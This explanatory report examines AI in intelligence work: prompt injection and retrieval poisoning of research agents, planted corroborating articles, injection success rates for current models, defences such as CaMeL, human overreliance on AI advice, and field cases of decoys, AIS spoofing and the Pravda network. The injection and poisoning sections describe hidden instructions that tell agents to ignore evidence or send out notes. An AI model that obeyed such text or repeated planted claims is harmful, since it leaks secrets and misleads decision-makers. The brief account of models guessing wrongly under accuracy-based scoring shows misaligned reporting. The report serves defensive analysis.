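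The closest large test concerned news. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Serious sourcing faults, such as missing or misleading attribution, appeared in 31 per cent, and major inaccuracies in 20 per cent. In an earlier BBC test, the assistants altered or invented 13 per cent of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles.

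These percentages are probably too high for today's best models, because the journalists tested free consumer versions from the middle of 2025. Broadcasters also compete with AI assistants for audiences, which gives them an interest in the result. The finding that sourcing faults were more common than inaccuracies is still useful to an intelligence agency, because analysts need to know which source a claim came from before they can describe that source's quality.

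Some fabrication comes from the way developers score their models. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that tests based on accuracy reward guessing, because a wrong answer costs no more than admitting ignorance. Their example was a set of hard factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

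o4-mini, the more accurate model, gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-thinking-mini. If a right answer adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts *w*, o4-mini scores 24 − 75*w* per hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26*w*. GPT-5-thinking-mini is therefore the better choice whenever the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 4 per cent of the benefit from a right one.

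OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an older model. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was much less likely to repeat the reported error. Because OpenAI chose only conversations with reported errors, the test doesn't measure how often Astra makes errors in normal use.

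### From a hostile document to a false report

A *research agent* is a language model that plans a series of searches, reads the results and writes a report with citations. An analyst might ask one whether the launchers are still near the border. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) surveys attacks on these agents and groups the attacks by the stage of the work they affect.

1. **Retrieval.** The agent searches the web, and a hostile page appears among the results.
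2. **Planning.** The agent uses what it has read to choose its next searches. If an early page reports that the launchers went back to their depot for repairs, the agent may start searching for news of the repairs.
3. **Evidence integration.** The agent compares the documents it has collected and settles on an answer where they disagree.
4. **Report generation.** The agent writes up the answer in confident prose, with the hostile page as one of its citations.

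An attack is a prompt injection if the page contains instructions for the agent, such as hidden text telling it to ignore everything published since Monday or to send its notes to an outside address. This can work because the model receives the analyst's request and the page as one stream of text and has to infer which instructions to follow.

In *retrieval poisoning*, the page contains only a false claim, such as "the launchers returned to their depot on Tuesday", with no instructions for the agent to refuse. An agent that repeats the claim and cites the page has reported what the sources contain, as the analyst asked.

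### Three articles by one author

An opponent can make a single false claim look corroborated by publishing it more than once. Suppose the analyst, using genuine sources, estimates a 10 per cent chance that the launchers have left the border. The opponent then plants three articles. A local news site cites residents as saying that the launchers returned to their depot. A defence blog tells the same story in different words and adds an old photograph of the depot. A third site, in another language, describes the withdrawal, citing "several reports". The agent finds all three and writes that multiple outlets confirm the withdrawal.

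How much the articles should change the analyst's mind depends on where they came from. The odds of a withdrawal are initially 1 to 9. If an honest report of a withdrawal is four times as likely to appear when the launchers have left as when they have not, each independent report multiplies those odds by four.

| What the three articles really are | Odds multiplied by | Chance the launchers have left | Chance they are still there |
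|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent reports | 64 | 88% | 12% |
| One honest report and two copies | 4 | 31% | 69% |
| Three articles by someone who would publish them either way | 1 | 10% | 90% |

If the commander thinks an attack on parked aircraft is four times as bad as moving them needlessly, then under the cost rule the commander moves them when the chance that the launchers are still there exceeds 20 per cent. An analyst who accepts the agent's count of sources reports 12 per cent, so the aircraft stay where they are. If an attack were 1,000 times as bad as a needless move, the threshold would be much lower, so the commander would move the aircraft and the deception would fail.

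Copies of a claim are hard to recognise when they are worded differently, and a language model can reword them in seconds. An opponent can also spread copies on a large scale. The Pravda network of Russian-linked websites, for example, republishes claims in many languages.

### Experiments with planted documents

The best-known early experiment is *PoisonedRAG* (2024), by Wei Zou and colleagues. It tested *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software finds the passages most relevant to a question and gives them to a language model with the question. The researchers chose a false answer for each test question and wrote five passages to support it. Each passage had to look relevant enough for the software to retrieve it and lead the model to the false answer. When the researchers added these passages to collections of millions of texts, the model gave the false answer about 90 per cent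 of the time or more.

The model in this test normally received only five passages, so the planted ones could make up nearly all of its evidence. The result therefore shows more about how easily an opponent can dominate a search than about how a model weighs conflicting sources. When the researchers gave the model 50 passages, with planted text making up at most a tenth of the total, the attack still succeeded about 40 per cent of the time.

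In 2024, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou tested six language models on more than 1,200 questions and found that a false passage overrode a model's correct answer more than 60 per cent of the time. This happened less often the further the passage was from the truth. A false report that places launchers at a nearby depot would therefore be more likely to mislead a model than one that places them on the other side of the country. Telling the model to rely on its training instead would not help much, because intelligence questions are usually about later events.

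Researchers disagree about which features of a document persuade a model. Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein reported in 2024 that models relied heavily on how relevant a web page was to the question and largely ignored scientific references and a neutral tone. But *FORGE* (2026), a study of attacks on research agents, describes a 2025 attack called AuthChain that succeeded by adding signs of authority to a false document. The tests used different questions and models, so both results may be right. Either way, an opponent can easily fake relevance and an authoritative style. A source's record of accuracy is much harder to fake, but a model can't determine it from the text of a page.

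*DRNOISE* (2026) gives reason to doubt that research agents are harder to fool than the simple systems in these early tests, even though the agents read more and can look for further evidence. It tested agents on tasks whose correct answers they could recover from the available records, then added one plausible document with a false conclusion. Agents often adopted that conclusion on tasks they had previously solved. Some never found the evidence against it, and others gave the false answer even after retrieving decisive evidence.

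The experiment shows what can happen once an agent has access to a hostile document, but not how often an opponent could get such a document to the agent. The test was also comparatively easy because the records contained the truth, whereas for many intelligence questions the only written evidence comes from people with a reason to lie.

*FORGE* examines the planning stage, where an early false document can steer the agent's later searches toward more of the attacker's documents. In the launcher example, an agent that has read about repairs will search for the depot and is likely to find the other two articles. Its search history will look thorough, even though every search after the first rested on the same false premise. Running a few searches that the analyst chooses before the agent has read anything would limit this effect.

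An opponent doesn't even need a website. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) studies false text added to pages that agents already retrieve, such as a comment on a popular Reddit thread. The attacker doesn't need to know which model an agency uses or what its analysts ask. One measure of a page's reach is its *recurrence*:

recurrence = (questions for which the agent retrieves the page) / (all questions tested on the topic).

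If the agent retrieves a thread for 12 of 20 questions about a border dispute, the thread's recurrence is 0.6. A comment on the thread may affect fewer than 60 per cent of the answers, because the search tool might cut the page off before the comment, and the agent might ignore the comment or cite the thread without repeating the false claim. The study therefore counts separately how often the altered text reaches the agent, how often the agent cites the page and how often the claim appears in the answer.

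*Security of Deep Research Agents* analysed only which pages the commercial research tools from OpenAI and Google retrieved and cited, without carrying out a complete attack on them. It shows that user-written pages are a possible way to attack these tools, but not how often the tools would repeat a planted claim. An earlier study did use forum posts to lead commercial agents to malicious websites.

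### Prompt-injection rates for current models

Developers publish far more figures on false instructions than on false facts. The most comparable figures come from a set of attacks that the security company Gray Swan built with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. Gray Swan collected the attacks from public contests and kept about 1,800 that worked well across different models. In each test, an agent that is coding, using software tools or operating a computer encounters a hidden instruction to do something irreversible, such as leaking private data or deleting files.

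Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an attack success rate of 0.1 per cent on a single attempt and 1.0 per cent when the attacker has 15 attempts. OpenAI reports 8.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra with 15 attempts, down from 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had its safeguards on, while Fable had Anthropic's standard filters but none of its specific protections against prompt injection. The companies also used slightly different versions of the attack set. Neither difference seems likely to explain an eightfold gap.

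OpenAI's internal test gave a more favourable result, with Astra resisting 99.79 per cent of indirect injections. The company generated those attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses to train its models, so Astra had been trained against a similar attacker. A failure rate of 0.21 per cent still matters to an agency that processes hostile text in bulk. If an agent reads 1,000 pages that each contain one such attack, and the attacks succeed independently at that rate, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will work.

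Anthropic reports a harder test for coding agents, in which an automated attacker from Gray Swan refines its attacks and gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Neither the Gray Swan set nor OpenAI's percentage shows how a model would fare against an attacker who keeps trying new approaches. The table compares this test's results with those on the fixed set. *Probes* are Anthropic's detectors for text that looks like an injected instruction.

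| Model | Fixed set, 15 attempts | Refined attacks, share that succeed | Scenarios broken at least once | Scenarios broken with probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 does much better than its predecessor on the fixed set but hardly any better against refined attacks. Opus 5 does worse than Fable 5.1 on the fixed set but resists refined attacks better. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 resists them better still, with seven scenarios broken without probes. The fixed set also covers tasks other than coding, which may explain part of the reversal. A buyer who used only the fixed set would still have ranked the models wrongly for this task.

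With probes on, 2.05 per cent of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. If that chance had been the same in all 40 scenarios, an attacker making 200 attempts in each would have succeeded at least once in about 39 of them, but the attacker did so in only 18. Some tasks are evidently much easier to attack than others, so an agency needs results for its own tasks.

Anthropic calls these conditions deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the target system and risk being detected each time they try. A foreign intelligence service is less limited than most attackers because it can buy access to the same commercial model, practise in private and publish only what works, though it might not be able to reproduce the agency's own instructions and tools. However, Gray Swan had developed its attacker against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones, so an attacker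 trained on Fable 5.1 itself might do better.

The Gray Swan benchmark counts harmful actions, so its rates are a poor guide to the safety of a summary. An injected instruction might tell the model to leave out one paragraph or replace "likely" with "unlikely". Either change would make the assessment wrong without any loss of files or passwords. A model that refuses to email secrets to a stranger may also refuse these smaller requests, but the published rates don't show that it would.

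### Defences against false instructions

One approach is to train models to treat the documents they read as data and take instructions only from the user and developer. OpenAI does this by having GPT-Red attack its models during training. It reports that, on its hardest test of direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. Developers can also label outside text, or scan it for suspicious instructions before the model acts on it.

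In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. For most of the defences, the originally reported success rate for attackers was near zero. When the attacks were adapted to each defence, the rate rose above 90 per cent for most of them. The study predates the September 2026 models, so it does not show that their protections would fail in the same way, but it is a good reason to discount any figure from a test in which the attacker did not adapt.

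CaMeL, a stricter defence designed by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, splits the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan. The other reads the untrusted documents but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software controls where information may go. This design doesn't rely on the model to recognise an attack. The system completed 77 per cent of tasks on a standard benchmark, compared with 84 per cent without the protection.

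That is a minor drawback for an assistant that handles email, but a more serious one for open-ended research, where an investigator has to follow leads that turn up in the documents. Debenedetti and colleagues also acknowledge that CaMeL, which protects actions and the flow of data, can't stop a hostile email from making the model summarise it wrongly.

Limiting what a model may do can also protect secrets without preventing false reports. Anthropic warns that any agent that can both read private data and act on a user's behalf is exposed to injection. An agency can separate these abilities by having one agent search the web without access to classified files and another read those files without an outside connection. The first agent's search terms also need checking, since they could reveal what the agency wants to know. These limits would prevent a successful injection from leaking secrets,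 but it could still make the web agent report that the launchers had gone.

### Defences against false facts

None of the defences against false instructions stops the three planted articles, because the articles contain no instruction for a probe to detect and an agent that summarises them takes no forbidden action. The agency needs to establish where the articles' claim came from and whether other evidence supports it.

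Provenance checks help with the first task. Software can look for shared ownership, recently created sites, reused photographs and the earliest appearance of a claim. If it traces all three articles to one origin, the analyst's estimated probability that the launchers have left falls from 88 to at most 31 per cent. A digital signature can prove that a particular outlet published an article and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the article is true, and it offers no protection against an outlet the opponent controls. Ratings of whole websites also fail to catch a false comment on a genuine, popular forum, where the software would have to assess the comment's author and date separately.

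Another approach is to limit the influence of any one document. In 2024 Chong Xiang and colleagues proposed having a model answer the question from each passage separately and then combining the answers. For some questions, they could prove that a small number of corrupted passages would not change the result. In a simple vote, seven genuine articles would defeat three planted ones. But there may be only two genuine articles about an obscure military depot, in which case the three planted ones would win. Voting also discounts a single well-placed source who contradicts everyone else, even though intelligence agencies recruit such people because they know things that newspapers haven't reported.

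*DRNOISE* recommends that agents check direct claims against the underlying records before reaching a conclusion. For the launchers, those records would be recent satellite images of the border and the depot. The opponent can't change the images by publishing another article, though it could still hide the launchers or put decoys at the depot. Checking every claim this way would use up the time the summary was supposed to save, so an agency could check only the claims that would change a decision, such as the reported withdrawal that keeps the commander's aircraft on the ground.

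## Experiments and interviews with people who use the output

Agencies often defend an imperfect system by saying that a person reviews its output before anyone acts on it. That review can remove most of the errors, but only if the person and the machine make different ones. Suppose software misses 10 per cent of missile launchers, and an analyst examining the same images also misses 10 per cent. If their errors are independent, both will miss 1 per cent of the launchers. If the analyst overlooks half of the launchers that the software missed, both will miss 5 per cent.

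The analyst's overall miss rate wouldn't reveal the difference. Someone who overlooks 50 of the 100 launchers the software missed and 50 of the 900 it found still has a miss rate of 10 per cent. To learn how much the review helps, an agency has to measure how many of the software's errors the analyst repeats. It could do this by mixing images that the software got wrong in tests into the analyst's ordinary work, as airports insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray screening.

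Both calculations assume that the analyst looks at every image. An analyst who sees only the flagged ones can't recover anything the software missed. If that analyst also wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the correct flags, the combined miss rate rises from 10 to 19 per cent. An analyst who catches nine in ten false alarms cuts their rate from 5 to 0.5 per cent. Reviewing flags is therefore a sensible safeguard against striking the wrong truck, but in this example it nearly doubles the number of launchers missed.

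People and machines can make errors on the same cases because those cases are hard for both, such as a launcher under a net, or because of automation bias. A person with this bias may follow a machine's wrong advice (an error of *commission*) or miss something because the machine raised no alarm (an error of *omission*). The opposite fault, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting a machine's advice when it should be followed.

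### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, after giving an answer, they received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right.

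People with a moderate background in AI (knowledge, familiarity and experience) relied on the AI most. They had a 25 per cent chance of switching their answer after AI advice, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

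Switching on advice was reasonable, though, because the average participant got only 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected an error rather than creating one rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased. Experience seems to have made them better at judging when to take advice, although the researchers did not assign it at random, and people with more of it may differ in other ways.

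Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 per cent.

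Training may explain the gap, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the surveys were also three years apart, and chatbots became common in between. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice compared with 52, though the statistical model adjusted for this. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

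The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In this experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so an unfounded assurance from a supplier might have swayed the cadets just as much.

The paper's figures for algorithm aversion are harder to accept. It reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. But the cadet figure is based on 516 trials, about as many as the design would produce for all AI advice in the easier rounds (236 × 5 × 4/9, or 524). The count therefore seems to include trials where the cadet was already right and the AI agreed, so the cadet had no reason to change the answer.

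### People who made a good system worse

Face matching gives much clearer evidence of people relying too little on a good system. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 members of the US public 78 pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds each. Participants said whether the photographs showed the same person, saw a simulated recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

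Participants were right 65.3 per cent of the time alone and 78.9 per cent with the system's help. They would have reached 92.3 per cent by copying the system's answers every time. The table gives approximate error rates calculated from the experiment's published counts.

| | Pairs the system got right | Pairs the system got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants wrong before seeing its answer | 33% | 56% |
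| Participants wrong after seeing its answer | 17% | 73% |

Participants already did worse on the pairs that the system got wrong, partly because the researchers had chosen pairs that were difficult for a real algorithm. Seeing the wrong answer made them worse still, so they repeated nearly three-quarters of the system's errors. They could hardly tell good advice from bad. When the system disagreed with them, they switched to its answer about 49 per cent of the time if it was right and 40 per cent if it was wrong.

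In 1,000 such pairs, the system alone would make 77 errors. Participants with the final say would correct about 20 of those and add about 154 of their own. Time pressure made them change their answers more often, but it did not make them significantly more likely to accept the system's errors. The experiment included only two such errors at each viewing time, so it could easily have missed an effect.

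These participants were untrained, and the photographs vanished before the system's answer appeared, whereas an analyst can usually look again. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) kept the faces on the screen with the AI's answer. In its first experiment, with 94 students, those who had AI help still did no better on average than the AI alone, and when the AI was wrong, they did worse than students without help.

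People can also continue to defer to an AI's advice after they stop receiving it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which people classified samples of dark and light cells. On the samples where the AI gave wrong recommendations, participants made errors 4 per cent of the time without AI, 35 per cent with it, and 32 per cent with it if the researchers had warned them that it could err. After the researchers removed the AI, the error rate on such samples was still 24 per cent for people who had used it without the warning and 15 per cent for those who had been warned, compared with 6 per cent for people who had never had help. An analyst who has worked with a tool for months may therefore not be an independent check on it, even when working without it.

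Hua and colleagues note that statistically combining separate human and machine decisions can be more accurate than either alone. This keeps the person's answer independent, but every case has to be decided twice. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer reduces overreliance. But participants in the face and aircraft experiments decided first, and many still abandoned correct answers.

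### Showing accuracy, scores and reasons

Telling people how accurate a system is may not improve their performance. Kokje and colleagues told their students that the AI was 95 per cent accurate, 70 per cent accurate or of unknown accuracy, while its true accuracy stayed near 93 per cent. The three labels made no significant difference to performance.

In another of their experiments, 75 people saw the AI's answer either alone or with a percentage showing how similar it rated the two faces. The score raised accuracy by 1.13 points, but it helped only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, people did slightly worse with the score, though the difference could be chance.

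Explanations have a similar weakness. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept more of the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. The team was no more accurate than when people saw only the answer and a confidence figure. *Trusting the Tool* reports that an explanation does reduce overreliance when it makes checking the answer much easier than solving the problem from scratch. A box drawn around a suspected launcher makes checking easier because the analyst can look inside it, but a paragraph on why an enemy commander will probably withdraw does not. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) similarly distinguishes a tank detector, which a person can check against the sensor data, from a forecast of enemy intent, which nobody can check in advance.

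Even when people can check AI output, the effort required affects how many errors they correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer. An approval screen with one button to accept an output and a form to fill in to reject it would encourage people to leave errors uncorrected.

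### Soldiers and a replica targeting system

The experiment closest to real targeting work is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a detailed replica of a decision support system. Participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, but adding explanations reduced the aversion.

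This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically approve whatever a machine recommends. It doesn't show that their reluctance was a mistake, because that depends on how good the recommendations were. Greater acceptance after an explanation doesn't show better judgment either, since explanations can also persuade people to accept wrong advice.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reported the opposite problem in two earlier experiments on simulated threat identification. Random advice from a robot reduced participants' accuracy by about 20 per cent, but they were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. Both results suggest that people resist a machine more when following it would mean killing someone. If so, human review may guard better against a wrongful strike than against a missed threat.

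All these experiments can establish cause and effect because the researchers controlled the advice and knew the right answers. But nobody died when a participant was wrong, and no superior was waiting for a target. Participants also knew they were being studied, and they didn't have to judge a source whose identity was kept from them. The effects may therefore have the same direction in an operations room but a different size.

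### British officials and AI-enriched intelligence

Senior officials usually read an assessment that an analyst wrote partly from a classifier's output, and rarely see the output itself. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, studied this process for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for ministers, and the signals agency GCHQ commissioned the work. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to invented classifier results about a threat to an election.

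The officials scrutinised the AI-based findings much more than they normally scrutinise other intelligence. All were uncomfortable with the uncertainty of models that nobody could interpret, and they wanted corroboration from sources people could understand. Only a minority asked how the developers had trained or tested the system. The officials trusted AI more to detect an event than to explain why it had happened, and they regarded its findings as a reason to investigate but not enough for high-stakes action.

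Those instincts are sensible, but having them is not the same as understanding an error rate. The officials' technical knowledge varied greatly. Most participants thought a finished report need say little more than that AI had played a part, because the analyst would already have taken the model's limitations into account.

Hughes and colleagues propose doing this in stages. Analysts would reduce the technical measures, such as precision and recall at different thresholds, to two ratings, one for the model's accuracy and one for its past consistency. They would then combine these into a single rating of "statistical confidence", which would help determine the wording of the assessment. The combined rating is easy to read, but it discards the difference between a miss and a false alarm. In the invented launcher test, only 25 per cent of flagged images contained a launcher, but 99.6 per cent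 of unflagged images contained none, and a single rating cannot convey both results.

The report recommends official guidance on when to mention AI and which standard terms to use for its limitations. Reports should stay readable for non-specialists, with technical detail available on request. It also recommends training for analysts and decision-makers, optional expert briefings before high-stakes meetings, and formal accreditation of AI systems. It does not recommend avoiding AI, because analysts who ignore a useful tool may miss important material.

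Interviews and a single exercise are a good way to learn what officials believe and which questions they ask, but they can't show how often officials would act on a wrong assessment. The exercise also had no comparison group that received the same findings without any mention of AI. Hughes and colleagues did not study attacks on the systems, so they did not test whether officials' demand for corroboration would work against an opponent who plants corroborating evidence.

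### What readers take "likely" to mean

Even a perfectly calibrated assessment can mislead if the reader interprets its words differently from the writer. In 2019 Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the vocabulary of Directive 203 on 924 people online. Participants read statements containing terms such as "very unlikely" and gave the probability they thought each conveyed. When the terms appeared alone, participants' interpretations matched the directive's ranges 32 per cent of the time on average. Printing the range in brackets after the term raised this to 66 per cent. Putting the ranges in a table that readers could open, or in a note that appeared under the mouse pointer, did not help much.

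Suppose a commander should move aircraft whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 20 per cent, and an assessment calls an attack "unlikely", which under the directive means 20 to 45 per cent. A commander who takes the word to mean 10 per cent will leave the aircraft in place. The participants were not ministers or generals, who may know the scale better, but printing the range beside the word adds only a few characters per sentence. Any new standard phrase for the limits of an AI system will probably also need the system's miss rate and false alarm rate printed beside it.

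## Field observations and case reports

Reports from real operations show what opponents have tried and how far a mistake can spread before someone catches it. They are harder to interpret than experiments because outsiders rarely know what data the software received or what the right answer was. Many of the best-documented cases involve deliberate deception, with methods ranging from wooden rocket launchers to millions of propaganda articles. But two of the most serious errors of 2026, a false report about a Chinese ship and the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, seem to have happened without any interference from an opponent.

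### Wooden launchers and tyres

John Hudson of The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that Ukraine had built wooden copies of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher. Russian drones spotted the copies and sent their positions to warships in the Black Sea. According to Ukrainian officials, the ships fired at least ten cruise missiles at the copies within a few weeks. The officials had an obvious interest in telling this story, but a US diplomat also told Hudson that Russia claimed to have hit more of the launchers than the United States had sent, so Russia was either counting copies as real launchers or making up numbers.

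Camouflage raises a classifier's miss rate, and decoys lower its precision. In the invented test of 1,000 satellite images, the classifier flagged 65, of which 16 contained a launcher. Suppose the opponent puts out 40 wooden copies of a launcher, each in a new image, and the classifier flags them at the same rate as real launchers. It now flags 97 images, and its precision falls from 25 to 16 per cent. More training on ordinary photographs won't help much, because a good copy looks like a launcher. A thermal camera might do better, since a wooden copy has no warm engine.

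Nothing in Hudson's account indicates that software chose the targets, but some disguises seem to be meant for software. In September 2023 satellite images showed car tyres covering the wings of Russian bombers at Engels air base, and many observers took them for protection against small drones. A year later The War Zone reported a different explanation from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, who cited tyres on wings as an example of what makes an aircraft hard for many computer-vision models to recognise.

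Covering aircraft with tyres may be the closest public example of an evasion attack in a war. Some missiles compare what their camera sees with a stored picture, and tyres would break up the aircraft's outline. Nobody has published a count of missiles that missed because of the tyres. Unlike the computed patterns used in laboratory tests of camouflage, tyres require no access to a model.

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a test in which engineers working with DARPA spent six days teaching a system to detect people, then asked eight US Marines to approach it unseen on the seventh. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of them. Eight successes are compatible with a true evasion rate as low as 69 per cent, even if the attempts were independent, but the story shows how quickly people who have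 watched a system for a week can find inputs that its designers left out.

### False ship positions

Ships broadcast their identity, position and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System, or AIS. The messages carry no proof of who sent them. A crew can switch the transmitter off or enter false details, and an outsider can create messages that appear to come from a ship that is somewhere else. An opponent can also *spoof* satellite navigation by transmitting a false signal, so that a ship's receiver calculates the wrong position and the ship broadcasts it, even if the crew is honest.

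In June 2021, false AIS ship-tracking data showed a British destroyer, HMS Defender, and a Dutch frigate, HNLMS Evertsen, approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton reported for USNI News that webcams showed both ships still at the quay in Odesa. Bjorn Bergman, who studies vessel tracking for the environmental group SkyTruth, later found false tracks for nearly 100 warships. Nobody has established who made them. False tracks like these could serve as a pretext for a confrontation or lead analysts to ignore a real approach.

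Smugglers use the same weakness to hide. In 2023 The New York Times found that the tanker Cathay Phoenix had broadcast a position off Japan while satellite images showed it at an oil terminal in Russia.

Satellite navigation spoofing affects many ships at once. *Above Us Only Stars*, a 2019 report by the research group C4ADS, counted 9,883 suspected incidents in and around Russia, Crimea and Syria, affecting 1,311 civilian ships. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the maritime data company Windward estimated that interference of all kinds affected about 970 ships a day in the Gulf. Such interference causes errors in every system that relies on the positions, so whoever causes it doesn't need to know how any particular classifier works.

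An agency might respond by flagging every ship whose broadcasts are missing or don't match other evidence, which would help it decide where to point a satellite even if few of the flagged ships were smugglers. Fernando Paolo and colleagues compared satellite images with AIS data in *Nature* in 2024 and found that 21 to 30 per cent of the activity of transport and energy vessels was missing from public tracking. Suppose 10,000 ships pass through a region, 100 of them are smugglers, and all the smugglers and a quarter of the other ships switch off their transmitters. The agency would flag every smuggler, but its precision would be only about 4 per cent.

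In the Odesa and Japan cases, images from a camera that the deceiver did not control showed that the signal was false. Software that combines sources can compare signals with images automatically, provided it treats a broadcast position as the sender's claim rather than a measurement.

### The Pravda network and the chatbots

In February 2024 VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, described a network of 193 websites that republish pro-Russian material, mostly from Russian state media and social media accounts. Researchers call it the Pravda network because many of the sites have "pravda", Russian for "truth", in their addresses. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated in 2025 that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people seem to read them, and the group suggested that the articles might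 be meant for the programs that collect text for language models, a practice it called "LLM grooming".

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested the idea in March 2025. It chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and asked ten leading chatbots about each in three ways: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Of the 450 answers, 33 per cent repeated the claim, 48 per cent debunked it and 18 per cent gave no information either way. Fifty-six answers linked to the network's articles.

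Maxim Alyukov and colleagues got a very different result in a study for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Only 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 per cent referred to the network's sites, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed or unverified. The references appeared mainly on subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. The researchers attributed these references to *data voids*, topics on which a search finds little good material, rather than to successful manipulation of the models.

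The choice of questions can explain much of the gap between the two studies. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim 40 per cent of the time when the question falls in a data void and 2 per cent of the time otherwise. If 8 per cent of the test questions fall in voids, the overall rate is 5 per cent. If 82 per cent do, the rate is 33 per cent. NewsGuard chose only claims that the network was pushing, and two of its three styles of question invited a false answer. Its rate is therefore weak evidence about ordinary use, and better evidence of what happens when somebody asks about a planted story.

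Data voids don't rule out manipulation either, because an opponent who wants a chatbot to repeat a claim would do best to publish on a subject nobody else has covered. The explanations differ more in their remedies. Developers should block the network's sites if its volume is the problem. If the problem is data voids, blocking will help only until someone fills them from new addresses, so reliable outlets need to cover the subject.

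The void explanation is little comfort to an intelligence agency, because the public mostly asks about well-covered subjects, while an analyst may ask about a depot in a border district that no independent journalist has visited. Neither study tested an agency's tools or could show whether the articles influenced the models during training or only turned up in a live search. The laboratory experiments reproduced the live-search route, known as retrieval poisoning.

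### Simple means and corrupted data

Most laboratory attacks on classifiers rely on the gradient. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, some of them engineers at Meta and at security companies, argued that this misrepresents real attacks. A deployed model is normally part of a larger system with fixed rules, limits on how often a user may try, and human reviewers. An attacker wants to get through the whole system and will use whatever method is easiest.

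One case study concerned a commercial detector that uses images to recognise phishing pages, the fake login screens that criminals build to steal passwords. Researchers examined 100 phishing pages that had left the detector uncertain. The criminals had used tricks such as blurring, cropping or replacing a company's logo, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had computed a gradient.

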